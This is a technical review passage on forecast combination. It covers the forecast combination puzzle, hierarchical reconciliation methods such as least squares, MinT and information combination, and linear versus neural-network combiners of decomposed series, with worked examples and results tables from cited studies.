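If the sub-models, the economy or the definition of a component changes, older periods give misleading information about the weights. Elliott and Liao (2025) point out in *Combining Forecasts* that when the weights are unstable, a regression on the record estimates their past average, and a shorter window brings back the estimation error.

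Suppose in the two-forecast example the best weight on f₂ rose from 0.5 to 1 twenty months ago, perhaps because somebody improved that sub-model. The plain sum now has the best weights and an MSE of 9. A regression on the last 60 months mixes 40 months from before the change with 20 from after it, so it gives f₂ a weight of about 0.67 and has an MSE of about 9.9. Dropping the 40 earlier months removes the bias but leaves only 20 months to fit on, and the MSE rises to 10.6.

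Kim and colleagues fitted corrections to the past errors of an existing model. One correction lowered the error by 7.5 per cent on data from an electricity transformer but raised it by 5.2 per cent on weather data. On the European demand forecasts, some corrections doubled the mean MSE in the zone where the published forecast was most accurate.

Their remedy is to combine the original forecast with two corrected versions, giving each a weight that shrinks as its recent errors grow. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Across 28 pairs of datasets and models, the result ranged from 0.15 per cent worse than the original forecast to 11.5 per cent better. The same method could guard against a learned combiner's errors, with the plain sum as the original forecast, but it needs a long enough run of outcomes to show which version is doing better.

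When only the level of the errors shifts, a much simpler method called *intercept correction* can help. It adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the sum's errors are otherwise unrelated over time, this removes the shift after one period but doubles the error variance when there is no shift. Adding half the latest error removes half the shift and raises the variance by 25 per cent. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) applies a related correction to the mean of rival forecasts and reports that a coefficient of about 0.5 is a robust starting point. It also reports that correcting one combined forecast requires much less estimation than correcting each forecast separately.

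### Why the equal-weight average is hard to beat

Error from estimating the weights is the leading explanation for the *forecast combination puzzle*. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson gave this name in 2004 to the repeated finding that simple combinations of rival forecasts beat sophisticated ones. The finding is puzzling because, in theory, the weights that minimise the error can never do worse than equal weights.

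A simple average of forecasts often beats a combination with estimated weights. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed this to the error in weights estimated from short records. When the best weights are close to equal, the equal-weight average avoids this error and is almost as accurate as the best weights would be. Smith and Wallis also recommended ignoring the covariances between forecast errors when estimating weights for competing forecasts, because estimating the covariances makes the weights less stable. They re-examined an earlier study of American forecasts and found that the advantage of the equal-weight average was too small to matter in practice.

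Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, put the argument in a formula. Take two unbiased rivals and the combination wf₁ + (1 − w)f₂. If w is an estimate that is independent of the current forecasts, the error variance is the variance for a fixed weight plus

var(w) × var(f₁ − f₂).

The extra term raises the whole curve of error variance against average weight. Equal weights are not estimated, so they stay on the lower curve, and their error variance can be below the minimum of the higher one. If the estimated weight w is correlated with the forecasts, the combination is also biased by the covariance of w with f₁ − f₂, even though both forecasts are unbiased. An intercept can absorb this bias, which was negligible in all of the simulations.

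Those simulations combined two simple forecasts of an artificial series and estimated the weight from 30 observations, with a million repetitions for each setting. When the best weight was one half, using the estimated optimal weight gave an error variance 3 to 4 per cent higher than using equal weights. This matches the increase expected from estimating one parameter, about 1/28, since the 30 observations supply 28 pairs of past errors. Weights estimated without the covariance did almost as well as equal weights.

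In another 13 settings, the two forecasts differed more in accuracy. The estimated optimal weight was up to 16 per cent better than equal weights, but clearly better in only five settings and worse in seven. Claeskens and colleagues say in their summary that estimated weights generally did better in these settings, which fits the weights that ignored the covariance more closely than the full optimal weights.

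A similar formula holds for components. The error in each weight multiplies the variation of a whole component forecast, which is usually much larger than the gap between two rival forecasts. But this larger variation also lets the regression estimate the weight more precisely, so each free weight adds about s²/T to the expected squared error in both problems.

### How much the best weights can gain

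Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the best weights offer little to begin with. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) therefore examines how much the best weights could gain. In the long-running American Survey of Professional Forecasters, forecasters' errors for real GDP had similar variances and strong positive correlations. Only one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters had negatively correlated errors. Positive correlations are natural, since an unforeseen shock affects every forecaster's error in the same way.

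Elliott and Liao assume that every forecast equals the best possible forecast plus noise, that the noise has equal variance, and that no correlations or best weights are negative. Under these conditions, the least favourable case for the equal-weight average is one where the best combination averages a subset of the forecasts and drops the rest. In one of their examples, two of the eight forecasts are independent and six are almost identical. The equal-weight average gives far too much weight to the six near-copies, and its MSE is 1.74, against 1.50 for the best weights and 1.61 for weights estimated from 100 periods. Averaging the subset of forecasts with the lowest past error gives an MSE of 1.53.

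Such cases are rare. When Elliott and Liao drew the correlations at random within their conditions, the best weights usually improved on equal weights by less than 5 per cent. Estimating m weights that must sum to one raises the MSE by about (m − 1)/T, which is 6 per cent for seven forecasts and 100 periods. Nearly all of the gains were smaller than that, and 90 per cent were smaller than the 3 per cent increase with 200 periods. In simulations with seven forecasts and 100 periods, the MSE was 1.40 with the best weights, 1.43 with equal weights and 1.50 with estimated weights.

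The result depends on requiring the best weights to be non-negative. When they could be negative, the MSE was 1.31 with the best weights, 1.40 with estimated weights and 1.47 with equal weights, so estimating the weights helped. In the survey data, equal weights beat estimated weights out of sample in about half of the 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters.

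Elliott and Liao's conditions apply to rival forecasts and do not carry over to components, but their point that relative gains are small when the outcome is hard to predict does. Suppose that every sub-model overreacts in the same way, so that the best weight on each forecast is 0.8. If the best combination explains half of the variance of the total, correcting the overreaction lowers the mean squared error by 6 per cent of s², and one shared weight breaks even after 35 periods. If it explains only a tenth, the gain is 0.7 per cent of s² and the break-even point is 291 periods. With ten separate weights, the break-even points rise to 188 and 1,596 periods.

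### Checking whether fixed weights are good enough

The error covariances of rival forecasts can show whether equal weights are the best ones. If the covariances are arranged in a square table, with the variances on the diagonal, equal weights minimise the error variance exactly when every row has the same sum. Each row sum measures how strongly one forecast's error moves with the combined error of all the forecasts, so when the sums are equal, moving a little weight from one forecast to another does not reduce the error variance. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this test the "Golden Criterion". They state the condition in terms of eigenvectors and describe it as missing from the literature, but Elliott's 2011 paper already contained it in the form of equal row sums.

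The forecasts do not have to be equally accurate to pass. Take three forecasts with these error covariances:

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Forecast 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Every row sums to 5, so equal weights are best, even though forecast 1 has twice the error variance of forecast 3. Forecast 1's errors covary less with those of the other forecasts, which offsets their higher variance.

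Estimated covariances never satisfy the condition exactly, so Feng and colleagues use it to explain how far to shrink optimal weights towards equal weights. They estimate optimal weights on one stretch of data, then use the next stretch to choose how to mix them with equal weights. The closer the covariances are to satisfying the condition, the closer the mixture is to equal weights. They tested this on forecasts of American stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate for 1996–2019, made with 13 predictors. One month ahead, the mixture beat the historical mean return by up to 5.4 per cent in squared error, even where equal weights and optimal weights each did worse than the mean. Its weights were close to equal at short horizons. At 12 and 24 months, methods that relied more on optimal weights did better. The gains shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to 2024.

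For components, equal row sums are beside the point. The corresponding test regresses the plain sum's past error on a constant and the component forecasts, as described earlier, and compares the improvement with the cost. The usual F statistic measures the improvement per estimated coefficient relative to the remaining error variance. It averages about 1 when the plain sum already has the best weights, and the combiner breaks even when it is about

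1 + T/(T − p − 2).

With 40 independent periods, this threshold is 2.1 for two forecasts and 2.4 for ten. The conventional 5 per cent significance level corresponds to an F of 2.9 for two forecasts and 2.1 for ten. The significance test is therefore stricter than necessary for two forecasts but too lenient for ten. With ten, a forecaster who adopts any statistically significant correction will sometimes replace the plain sum with a combiner whose expected error is larger.

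## What changes when a direct forecast of the total joins the component forecasts?

The direct forecast and the plain sum are both forecasts of the total, so a forecaster can combine them by weighting each and adding the results. If both are right on average, the weights should sum to one. A weight of w on the direct forecast then puts a weight of 1 − w on every component forecast in the sum.

A direct forecast of the total rarely equals the sum of the component forecasts, and this mismatch is a practical problem. Suppose a retailer's regional model forecasts sales of 106, while the models for its two stores forecast 70 and 30. The distribution centre might then stock 106 units while the stores order 100. Reconciliation replaces all three forecasts with new ones that add up, and the method used determines how much weight the direct forecast gets.

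D is the direct forecast, S is the plain sum, and G = D − S is the gap between them. In the example, G is 6.

### Least-squares reconciliation

The simplest method changes the forecasts as little as possible. *Least-squares reconciliation* looks for a new total and new components that add up and that minimise the sum of the squared changes. To close a positive gap, the total moves down and the k components move up, and these k + 1 moves must add up to G. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the moves are equal, so each is G/(k + 1). The new total is

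ỹ = D − G/(k + 1) = [k/(k + 1)]D + [1/(k + 1)]S.

With two components, the final total is two thirds of the direct forecast plus one third of the plain sum. For the retailer, the direct forecast and the plain sum differ by 6, so the direct forecast and the two store forecasts each move by 2 to close the gap. This gives a total of 104 and store forecasts of 72 and 32.

The weights depend only on the number of components, so the method needs no past data, but the weights don't reflect how accurate the forecasts are. With 76 regions, the direct forecast gets a weight of 98.7 per cent even if it is much worse than the sum.

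Because the true values also add up, least squares never increases the sum of the squared errors over the total and all the components together. This guarantee does not cover the total alone. If the stores sell exactly 70 and 30, the plain sum is right and the reconciled total is 4 too high.

### Minimum-trace reconciliation

*Minimum-trace reconciliation*, or MinT, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published in 2019, uses the covariances of the forecast errors to set the weights. Put the direct forecast and the component forecasts in one column, r. Let A be a matrix with a row of ones at the top and an identity matrix below it, so that multiplying A by a column of components gives the total followed by the components. Let W be the covariance matrix of the errors of the forecasts in r. The reconciled forecasts are

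r̃ = A(A′W⁻¹A)⁻¹A′W⁻¹r.

The terms to the right of the first A produce new component forecasts, and A then adds them up. Among all linear adjustments that introduce no bias, this one has the smallest sum of error variances over the total and the components. That sum is the trace of the reconciled errors' covariance matrix, hence the name. Least-squares reconciliation is the special case in which all the errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

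The formula becomes much simpler for a total with one layer of components. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, gives a second form of it, which in this case adds a share of the gap to each component forecast:

f̃ᵢ = fᵢ + ψᵢG, where ψᵢ = cov(eᵢ, G)/var(G)

and eᵢ is the error of fᵢ. Adding up the components gives

ỹ = S + wG = wD + (1 − w)S, where w = ψ₁ + … + ψₖ.

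MinT therefore has only one free weight for the total, however many components there are. Let u = y − S be the error of the plain sum and v = y − D the error of the direct forecast. Then G = u − v, and

w = [var(u) − cov(u, v)] / [var(u) + var(v) − 2cov(u, v)].

This is the formula that Bates and Granger published in 1969 for the best weights on two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity.

Suppose the direct forecast has an error variance of 12, the sum has one of 10, and the covariance of their errors is 8. Then the direct forecast's weight, w, is (10 − 8)/(10 + 12 − 16), or one third, and the variance of the combined error is (12 × 10 − 8²)/6, or 9.33. The direct forecast gets a third of the weight even though it is less accurate, because some of its errors offset those of the sum.

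Suppose the store errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 7 and 3, and their covariances with the direct forecast's error are 5.5 and 2.5. Their covariances with the gap are then 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing these by the gap's variance of 6 gives the shares of the gap added to each store forecast, 1/4 and 1/12. A gap of 6 therefore raises the store forecasts to 71.5 and 30.5, and the total is 102.

The table shows the error variance of the total for other weights.

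| Rule | Weight on the direct forecast | Error variance of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 10.00 |
| MinT | 1/3 | 9.33 |
| Equal weights | 1/2 | 9.50 |
| Least squares, two components | 2/3 | 10.00 |
| Least squares, ten components | 10/11 | 11.32 |
| Direct forecast | 1 | 12.00 |

By the no-intercept formula in the previous section, estimating a single weight raises the MSE by a fraction of only about 1/(T − 2), so in this example MinT beats the plain sum from about 17 periods onward. If the covariance were 10 instead of 8, the best weight on the direct forecast would be zero, as it is in Neubauer and Filzmoser's case of quarters that add up to a year.

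MinT assumes that every forecast in r is unbiased given one common set of data. Nguyen and colleagues consider this a very strong requirement, because it means that nothing in those data can predict any of the errors. Forecasts computed only from those data would meet it only if they equalled the conditional expectations, and then they would already add up. MinT still works when the forecasts are unbiased only on average, but it adjusts them using only the gaps, so it doesn't change forecasts that already add up, however poor they are.

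### Equal weights for the direct forecast and the sum

In the table, equal weights achieve three quarters of the possible gain without any estimation, which fits the evidence on the forecast combination puzzle. Cobb (2017), in *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components*, designed a reconciliation method that gives the direct forecast and the sum of the components equal weight in the total. Least squares reconciliation gives them unequal weights because it spreads the adjustment over k components, which makes the penalty for moving the sum small. Cobb measures each component's change in proportion to its size and raises the penalty on these changes until moving the sum is penalized as much as moving the direct forecast.

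When all the forecasts are equally reliable, the result is

ỹ = (D + S)/2, with every component forecast multiplied by ỹ/S.

For the retailer, the total becomes 103 and the stores 72.1 and 30.9. The method can also combine several models. With three direct forecasts and two complete sets of component forecasts, each of the five implied totals gets a weight of one fifth. A forecaster who trusts one source more can change the weights. The method requires positive component forecasts, so it suits levels of output better than growth rates.

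Cobb applied reconciliation to GDP forecasts for France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The forecasts of the total were as accurate as those from ordinary combination methods that ignore the components. The component forecasts were consistent with the total and about as accurate as those from the best single models, or more accurate.

### Hierarchies with several levels

With subtotals between the total and the components, there are several gaps instead of one. Take a country with a north and a south, each containing two regions. Four forecasts of the first northern region are available:

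- its own forecast;
- the forecast for the north minus that for the other northern region;
- the national forecast minus those for the other three regions;
- the national forecast minus those for the south and the other northern region.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* that MinT amounts to combining such forecasts for each bottom-level series. There is always one more independent forecast than there are totals and subtotals. Any linear reconciliation that introduces no bias is equivalent to forecasting each bottom-level series with a weighted combination of these forecasts, with weights that sum to one. The best weights for each series are the Bates–Granger weights, and adding up the resulting forecasts reproduces MinT exactly.

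In the retailer's example, which is the smallest case, the first store has two forecasts, its own of 70 and an indirect one of 106 − 30 = 76. The Bates–Granger weight on the indirect forecast is 1/4, as found above.

The proof also shows that the forecaster can compute the weights for each bottom-level series separately, and so can shrink the weights as well as the covariances. Shrinking the weights on all the indirect forecasts toward zero moves the total back toward the plain sum. Li and colleagues instead shrink them toward equal weights, using either squared or absolute penalties.

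They tested their methods on two Australian datasets, with a separate ARIMA model for each series. The first is daily electricity generation by source, with 23 series, 15 of them at the bottom level. The test covers the last 73 days of a 366-day record, with forecasts up to a week ahead. The second is monthly unemployment by state and length of job search, with 63 series, 48 of them at the bottom level. Here the forecasts run up to a year ahead from 21 successive months. The table gives root mean squared errors.

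| Method | Electricity, total | Electricity, all series | Unemployment, total | Unemployment, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted forecasts | 18.24 | 11.58 | 115.57 | 24.84 |
| Plain sum | 23.50 | 12.12 | 197.33 | 31.56 |
| Least squares | 18.20 | 11.39 | 127.69 | 22.95 |
| MinT, sample covariances | 18.33 | 11.16 | 139.84 | 24.14 |
| MinT, covariances shrunk toward zero | 18.18 | 11.09 | 148.79 | 24.74 |
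| MinT, covariances shrunk toward a common factor | 18.18 | 11.08 | 130.71 | 22.60 |
| As above, with an absolute penalty on the weights, series by series | 18.08 | 11.07 | 128.02 | 22.34 |

The plain sum was much worse than the direct, unadjusted forecast of the total in both datasets, by 29 and 71 per cent. In the electricity data, the best of the twenty reconciliation variants beat the direct forecast by 1.3 per cent, too little to mean much after trying that many. In the unemployment data, every method made the forecast of the total worse. Almost all the gains from reconciliation were at the lower levels.

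Wickramasuriya's theorems show that MinT could not have lost to the direct forecast if the covariances had been known and the forecasts unbiased, so the losses must come from the covariance estimates or from bias in the forecasts. Li and colleagues estimated the covariances from the models' one-step errors on the training data, then used them at every horizon up to twelve months. Errors from earlier years may also have been a poor guide to the errors in the unemployment test, which runs from roughly late 2020 to mid-2023, when unemployment fell quickly after the pandemic.

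### Estimating the covariances

A hierarchy of 63 series has 2,016 different variances and covariances, far more than the months in most records. The usual remedy is to multiply all the covariances by a factor between zero and one, leaving the variances unchanged. This makes the covariance matrix W easier to invert, but it can distort the weight on the total.

The distortion comes from the errors that components share. The earlier ten components each have an error variance of 1 and correlations of 0.3, so their sum has an error variance of 37. Suppose the direct forecast's error has a variance of 20 and a covariance of 20 with the sum's error. The best weight on the direct forecast is then one, and the sum adds nothing. If the forecaster sets all the covariances to zero, the sum appears to have an error variance of only 10, the direct forecast gets a weight of one third, and the true variance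 of the combined error is 27.6. Partial shrinkage has the same effect to a smaller degree.

The unemployment results fit this explanation. Shrinking the covariances toward zero raised the error for the total from 139.84 to 148.79, while shrinking them toward a pattern with one shared factor lowered it to 130.71. Under this pattern, each series' error is a multiple of a common error plus independent noise. Li and colleagues estimate the common error as each month's average error over all the series. The pattern has only 127 parameters and keeps the shared errors that matter for the total.

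Wickramasuriya used simulations to measure the effect of a short record. The hierarchy had 36 bottom-level series, six group totals and a grand total. Each bottom-level series depended on past values of others, and the forecasts came from separate ARMA models fitted to 100 periods. The table shows the percentage change in the total's MSE relative to the direct forecast, averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

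| Method | Training data, positive error correlations | New data, positive error correlations | New data, mixed error correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −41.5 | −18.2 | −46.5 |
| Least squares | −19.3 | −9.6 | −18.3 |
| MinT, sample covariances | −62.3 | −25.5 | −61.7 |
| MinT, covariances shrunk toward zero | −57.7 | −28.0 | −62.5 |
| Regression on all 43 forecasts | −87.9 | +4.1 | −57.6 |

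Here the plain sum beat the direct forecast, and shrinking the covariances toward zero helped slightly. The advantage was larger when some errors were negatively correlated, because they cancelled in the sum. The last method, an unrestricted regression of each series on all 43 forecasts, fit the training data best by far. But with positive error correlations, it was the only method that did worse than the direct forecast on new data. With 300 periods or more, it became the best method on new data too.

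The number of predictors explains the difference. Nguyen and colleagues show that MinT with sample covariances is the same as regressing past errors on past gaps. This hierarchy has seven gaps, one for each group total and one for the grand total. By the no-intercept formula, estimating seven weights from 100 periods raises the MSE by about 8 per cent, while estimating 43 weights raises it by about 77 per cent. MinT therefore has less to estimate than the 946 entries of the covariance matrix would imply.

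A single bad forecast can also spread through the hierarchy. If somebody enters 100 instead of 70 for the first store, the plain sum becomes 130 and least squares gives a total of 114 instead of 104. It also cuts the second store's forecast from 32 to 22, although nothing was wrong with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, attribute this sensitivity to MinT's penalty on squared changes and propose other penalties, such as one on absolute changes. In their simulations, penalizing absolute changes without estimating covariances did well at medium and long horizons, and sometimes best. This remedy needs a hierarchy with several levels. With only one gap, changing the total by 24 incurs the same penalty as changing either store by 24, so penalizing absolute changes cannot identify the faulty forecast.

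### Regressing every series on every forecast

Nguyen and colleagues' *information combination* method, described earlier, regresses each series in the hierarchy on all the forecasts, including the direct one. It drops the assumption that the forecasts are unbiased. The new forecasts add up because each coefficient in the equation for the total is the sum of the corresponding coefficients in the component equations. A forecaster who needs only the total can run that regression alone, which is the linear combiner with the direct forecast as an extra input.

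MinT predicts the sum's error, u, from the gaps alone, while information combination predicts it from the level of every forecast. Information combination can therefore correct forecasts that overreact or lack information contained in other forecasts, even when there is no gap.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods in the two hidden-factor experiments described earlier. In the first, each forecast uses only its own series' past. In the second, the forecast of x₂ also uses next period's value of the hidden factor z. The simulated figures below are MSEs summed over the total and its two components. The figures for the total alone follow from the equations of the process.

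| Method | Experiment 1, three series (simulated) | Experiment 1, total alone | Experiment 2, three series (simulated) | Experiment 2, total alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted forecasts | 8.600 | 4.99 | 7.776 | 4.99 |
| Plain sum | – | 5.04 | – | 2.80 |
| Least squares | 8.583 | 5.00 | 7.508 | 4.08 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.99 | 4.343 | 2.19 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 4.99 | 3.952 | 2.00 |

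In the first experiment, the direct forecast already contains all the useful information about z, so both MinT and information combination give it a weight of one and neither improves the forecast of the total. Information combination improves only the component forecasts, by replacing each with half the direct forecast. MinT cannot do this because its no-bias condition rules out splitting a total by fixed shares. Nguyen and colleagues use this case to refute a common claim that such "top-down" forecasts are always biased.

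In the second experiment, least squares does much worse than the plain sum because it moves the total toward the direct forecast, which uses no information about next period's z. MinT gives the direct forecast a weight of −0.87. When the x₂ sub-model has information that z will be high, the sum rises above the direct forecast, and the negative weight raises the total further. This correction is imperfect because the gap between the sum and the direct forecast also contains the errors of the two forecasts made without that information. Information combination uses the x₂ forecast itself and reaches the minimum.

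The experiments use the true parameters of the process and the true weights, so they show what each method could gain with unlimited data. Estimating the weights could reduce the accuracy of information combination much more than that of MinT, because the direct forecast and the component forecasts nearly duplicate each other. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a ridge or lasso penalty.

### The Australian tourism test

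Nguyen and colleagues then tested the methods on monthly visitor nights in Australia from 1998 to 2019. The hierarchy has the states, zones and regions described at the start, but with 77 regions instead of 76, for a total of 112 series. They modelled each series with ARIMA and with ETS, or exponential smoothing, which tracks a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern by giving recent data more weight. They fitted the models to a window of 120 months, forecast one to twelve months ahead, and then moved the window forward a month at a time, which gave 144 forecast dates.

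The table shows the percentage change in the MSE of the national total relative to the direct forecast, averaged over the twelve horizons. The information-combination rows use the versions with an intercept. "Scaled" means divided by the standard deviation before the regression.

| Method | ARIMA forecasts | ETS forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +59.1 | +34.4 |
| Least squares | +0.7 | −0.4 |
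| MinT, all covariances set to zero | +28.2 | +15.7 |
| MinT, covariances shrunk toward zero | +16.1 | +10.4 |
| Regression on all forecasts, no penalty | +300 | +2,403 |
| Information combination, ridge, no scaling | −6.3 | −7.0 |
| Information combination, ridge, forecasts scaled | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Information combination, ridge, forecasts and outcomes scaled | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| Information combination, lasso, no scaling | −4.4 | −6.9 |
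| Information combination, lasso, forecasts scaled | +0.2 | −7.5 |
| Information combination, lasso, forecasts and outcomes scaled | +6.4 | −5.9 |

The plain sum was far worse than the direct forecast at every horizon, probably because the regional series are noisy and separate models miss trends and seasonal movements that are clear in the national series. MinT's accuracy fell between the two, as the earlier calculation with ignored covariances suggests, and least squares hardly changed the national forecast. The regression without a penalty failed because it had 112 predictors for 120 months, for which the estimation formula implies an MSE about 17 times the minimum.

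Information combination with a penalty was the only approach that clearly improved the national total, but the size of the gain depends on the version. Nguyen and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty in advance, using the last 40 months of each window, but they compared all twelve combinations of penalty type, scaling and intercept on the test data. The best combination differed between the ARIMA and ETS forecasts. All twelve beat the direct forecast for ETS, but only the four without scaling did for ARIMA. The average gain over the six versions in the table was 0.5 per cent for ARIMA and 5.5 per cent for ETS. These averages are a fairer guide than the best row to the gain a forecaster could have expected beforehand.

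Ridge without scaling stands out for its consistency, improving the forecast of the national total by 6 to 7 per cent with both sets of forecasts. Without scaling, the penalty most strongly shrinks the weights of forecasts that vary little, which here are mostly those for small regions. The method therefore relies mainly on the national and state forecasts, which probably helps because the smallest components are so noisy.

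For the ARIMA forecasts, the gains were larger and varied less between versions at the regional level, where all six versions with an intercept cut the MSE by 11 to 14 per cent. For the ETS forecasts, the regional gains ranged from 1 to 9 per cent, a wider spread than for the national total. MinT with shrunken covariances cut the regional MSE by 6 per cent for ARIMA and 3 per cent for ETS.

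## Does a neural-network combiner improve on adding up the components?

There is little reliable evidence that a neural-network combiner improves on plain summation. The most detailed comparison is *An Experimental Study on Decomposition-Based Deep Ensemble Learning for Traffic Flow Forecasting* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which used data from five road sites in Melbourne. A neural network usually combined the component forecasts better than plain summation, but linear regression beat the network in 42 of 45 cases. The forecasts also used future values, a common error in this field that can produce large apparent gains.

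Most neural combiners of components are part of *decomposition-ensembles*. These methods use an algorithm to split one series into simpler series, forecast each one and merge the forecasts.

### From one series to a merged forecast

*Empirical mode decomposition* (EMD) splits off the fastest fluctuations first. The algorithm draws one smooth curve through the local peaks of the series and another through the local troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves from the series. It repeats this on the result until the average is close to zero everywhere. The result is the first *mode*, a series that oscillates around zero. The algorithm subtracts this mode from the original series and starts again on the rest to find a slower one. It stops when the rest has at most two peaks and troughs in total. The modes and this remainder add up to the original series, and the number of modes depends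 on the data.

EMD sometimes puts fluctuations of very different speeds into one mode, which makes the mode hard to forecast. *Ensemble EMD* (EEMD) reduces the problem by adding random noise to many copies of the series, decomposing each copy and averaging the results. Some noise remains after averaging, so the modes no longer add up exactly to the series. A later variant, CEEMDAN, adds noise separately at each stage, and its modes again add up exactly to the series.

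*Variational mode decomposition* (VMD) finds all the modes at once, and the forecaster chooses how many. Each mode has a centre frequency, such as one cycle a day, and the algorithm looks for modes that together reproduce the series while each stays close to its own centre. It repeatedly recomputes each mode from what remains of the series after subtracting the other modes, damping frequencies far from the centre, and then moves each centre to the average frequency of its mode. *Variational Mode Decomposition and Linear Embeddings are What You Need* (2024) describes VMD as more robust than EMD because EMD is sensitive to noise.

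Yu, Wang and Lai (2008), in *Forecasting crude oil price with an EMD-based neural network ensemble learning paradigm*, applied this approach to the two main oil prices, West Texas Intermediate and Brent. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the price series into modes with EMD.
2. Train a small neural network with one hidden layer on each mode, and use it to forecast that mode.
3. Merge the forecasts with an "adaptive linear neural network".

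Despite its name, the network in the third step computes a weighted sum. It has no hidden units, and its output is a + b₁f₁ + … + bₖfₖ, the same formula as the linear combiner's. The word "adaptive" refers to how it finds the weights. After each training example, it changes every weight in proportion to the latest error e and that weight's own input:

new bᵢ = old bᵢ + η × e × fᵢ,

where η is a small positive number. With small steps and many passes over the data, the weights approach those of a least-squares regression. The good results that Yu and colleagues report therefore support neural sub-models and a linear combiner, and they say nothing about nonlinear merging.

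Most forecasters who decompose a series add up the component forecasts, according to Deng, Qi and colleagues (2022) in *Operational Scheduling of Behind-the-Meter Storage Systems*. They mention one exception, by Qiu and others, who merged forecasts of electricity-price components using support vector regression, which can fit curved relationships and ignores errors below a set size. *Random vector functional link network* (2022), a review of one type of neural network, describes a study that trained such a network to merge component forecasts.

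### The cost of a hidden layer

Suppose a series has eight components, and a network with five hidden units combines their forecasts. Each hidden unit has a weight for each forecast and a constant, giving 9 × 5 = 45 parameters. The output has a weight for each hidden unit and a constant, adding six. The network therefore has 51 parameters, while a linear regression on the same forecasts has nine. Donaldson and Kamstra's version, which also keeps the linear terms, has 59.

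By the estimation formula given earlier, a regression fitted to 200 periods has an MSE about 5 per cent above the minimum with nine coefficients and about 34 per cent above it with 51. These figures are for regressions, and in a neural network, stopping training early or penalizing large weights reduces the excess error. But Wang and colleagues warn that neural combiners sometimes overfit and forecast poorly because they have more parameters to estimate.

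Random vector functional link networks have fewer parameters to estimate because the weights going into the hidden units are set at random and kept fixed. Only the output weights need estimating. The inputs also connect directly to the output, so a network with eight forecasts and five hidden units has 14 parameters to estimate: eight direct weights, five weights on the hidden units' outputs and a constant. Least squares can estimate them in one step, but the curves that the random weights produce may not suit the data.

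### When the components multiply

A network with a hidden layer can approximate a trend T multiplied by a seasonal factor S, which no weighted sum can do. Suppose that in the training data the trend is 100 or 200, and the seasonal factor is 0.8 in the low season and 1.2 in the high season. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear rule is

ŷ = −150 + T + 150S.

The table compares this rule with the true product. In the last two rows, the trend has grown beyond its range in the training data.

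| Trend | Seasonal factor | True total | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 70 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 130 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 170 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 240 | 230 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 240 | 270 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 360 | 330 |

The linear rule always forecasts the high season 60 above the low season, because that is the average gap in the training data. The true gap grows from 40 to 80 and then to 120. Splitting the series into a trend and a fixed seasonal swing of ±30, then adding them, gives the same forecasts.

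A network can approximate the product because

TS = [(T + S)² − (T − S)²]/4,

and two S-shaped curves back to back can imitate a square over a limited range. Four hidden units are therefore enough, but the network needs 17 parameters to imitate a multiplication that the forecaster could have written down. It also fails outside the range of its training data. The S-curves flatten out, so a network without direct linear terms has a maximum output, while the true total keeps growing with the trend. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, show a similar failure on a steadily rising series, where machine-learning models could hardly forecast above the range of their training data.

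Two simpler solutions have no combiner parameters to estimate. The forecaster can multiply the trend forecast by the seasonal factor forecast, or model the logarithm of the series and add the forecasts of its components. The earlier cautions about products and medians apply.

A learned nonlinear combiner is more useful when the forecaster suspects an interaction but doesn't know its form, as in the earlier example of regional demand on very hot days. Even then, the forecaster could instead add products such as f₁f₂ to the linear combiner, with one extra coefficient for each. Eight forecasts form 28 pairs, so a regression with every pair has 37 coefficients, fewer than the network's 51.

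### Studies that change only the combiner

To measure the effect of the combiner, a study has to keep the decomposition and the component forecasts fixed and change only how the forecasts are combined. Such studies are rare. Zhu and colleagues did this, as did a study of river flow described below, but both studies have serious flaws.

Zhu and colleagues used traffic counts recorded every minute from July to September 2016, along with two American datasets. They split the series with EMD, EEMD or CEEMDAN and kept five components. For each component they trained an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next. They then combined the same forecasts by addition, by linear regression or with a multilayer neural network. The first 70 per cent of the data was used for training, the next 10 per cent for tuning and the last 20 per cent, about 18 days, for testing.

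The table shows the results for Melbourne. Each figure is the root mean squared error averaged over five sites and three input lengths (120, 240 and 360 minutes).

| Decomposition | Plain sum | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 34.4 | 28.9 | 33.7 |
| EEMD | 29.6 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| CEEMDAN | 37.2 | 30.9 | 34.8 |

The linear regression beat the plain sum in all 45 combinations of decomposition, site and input length, and its average error was 20 per cent lower. The neural network beat the plain sum in 32, with an average error 9 per cent lower. It beat the regression in only three, all with CEEMDAN. The neural network probably had little nonlinearity to learn, because the decomposition algorithms produce components that are meant to be added. Lack of data is an unlikely reason for its weaker results, since the training period covered about 90,000 minutes.

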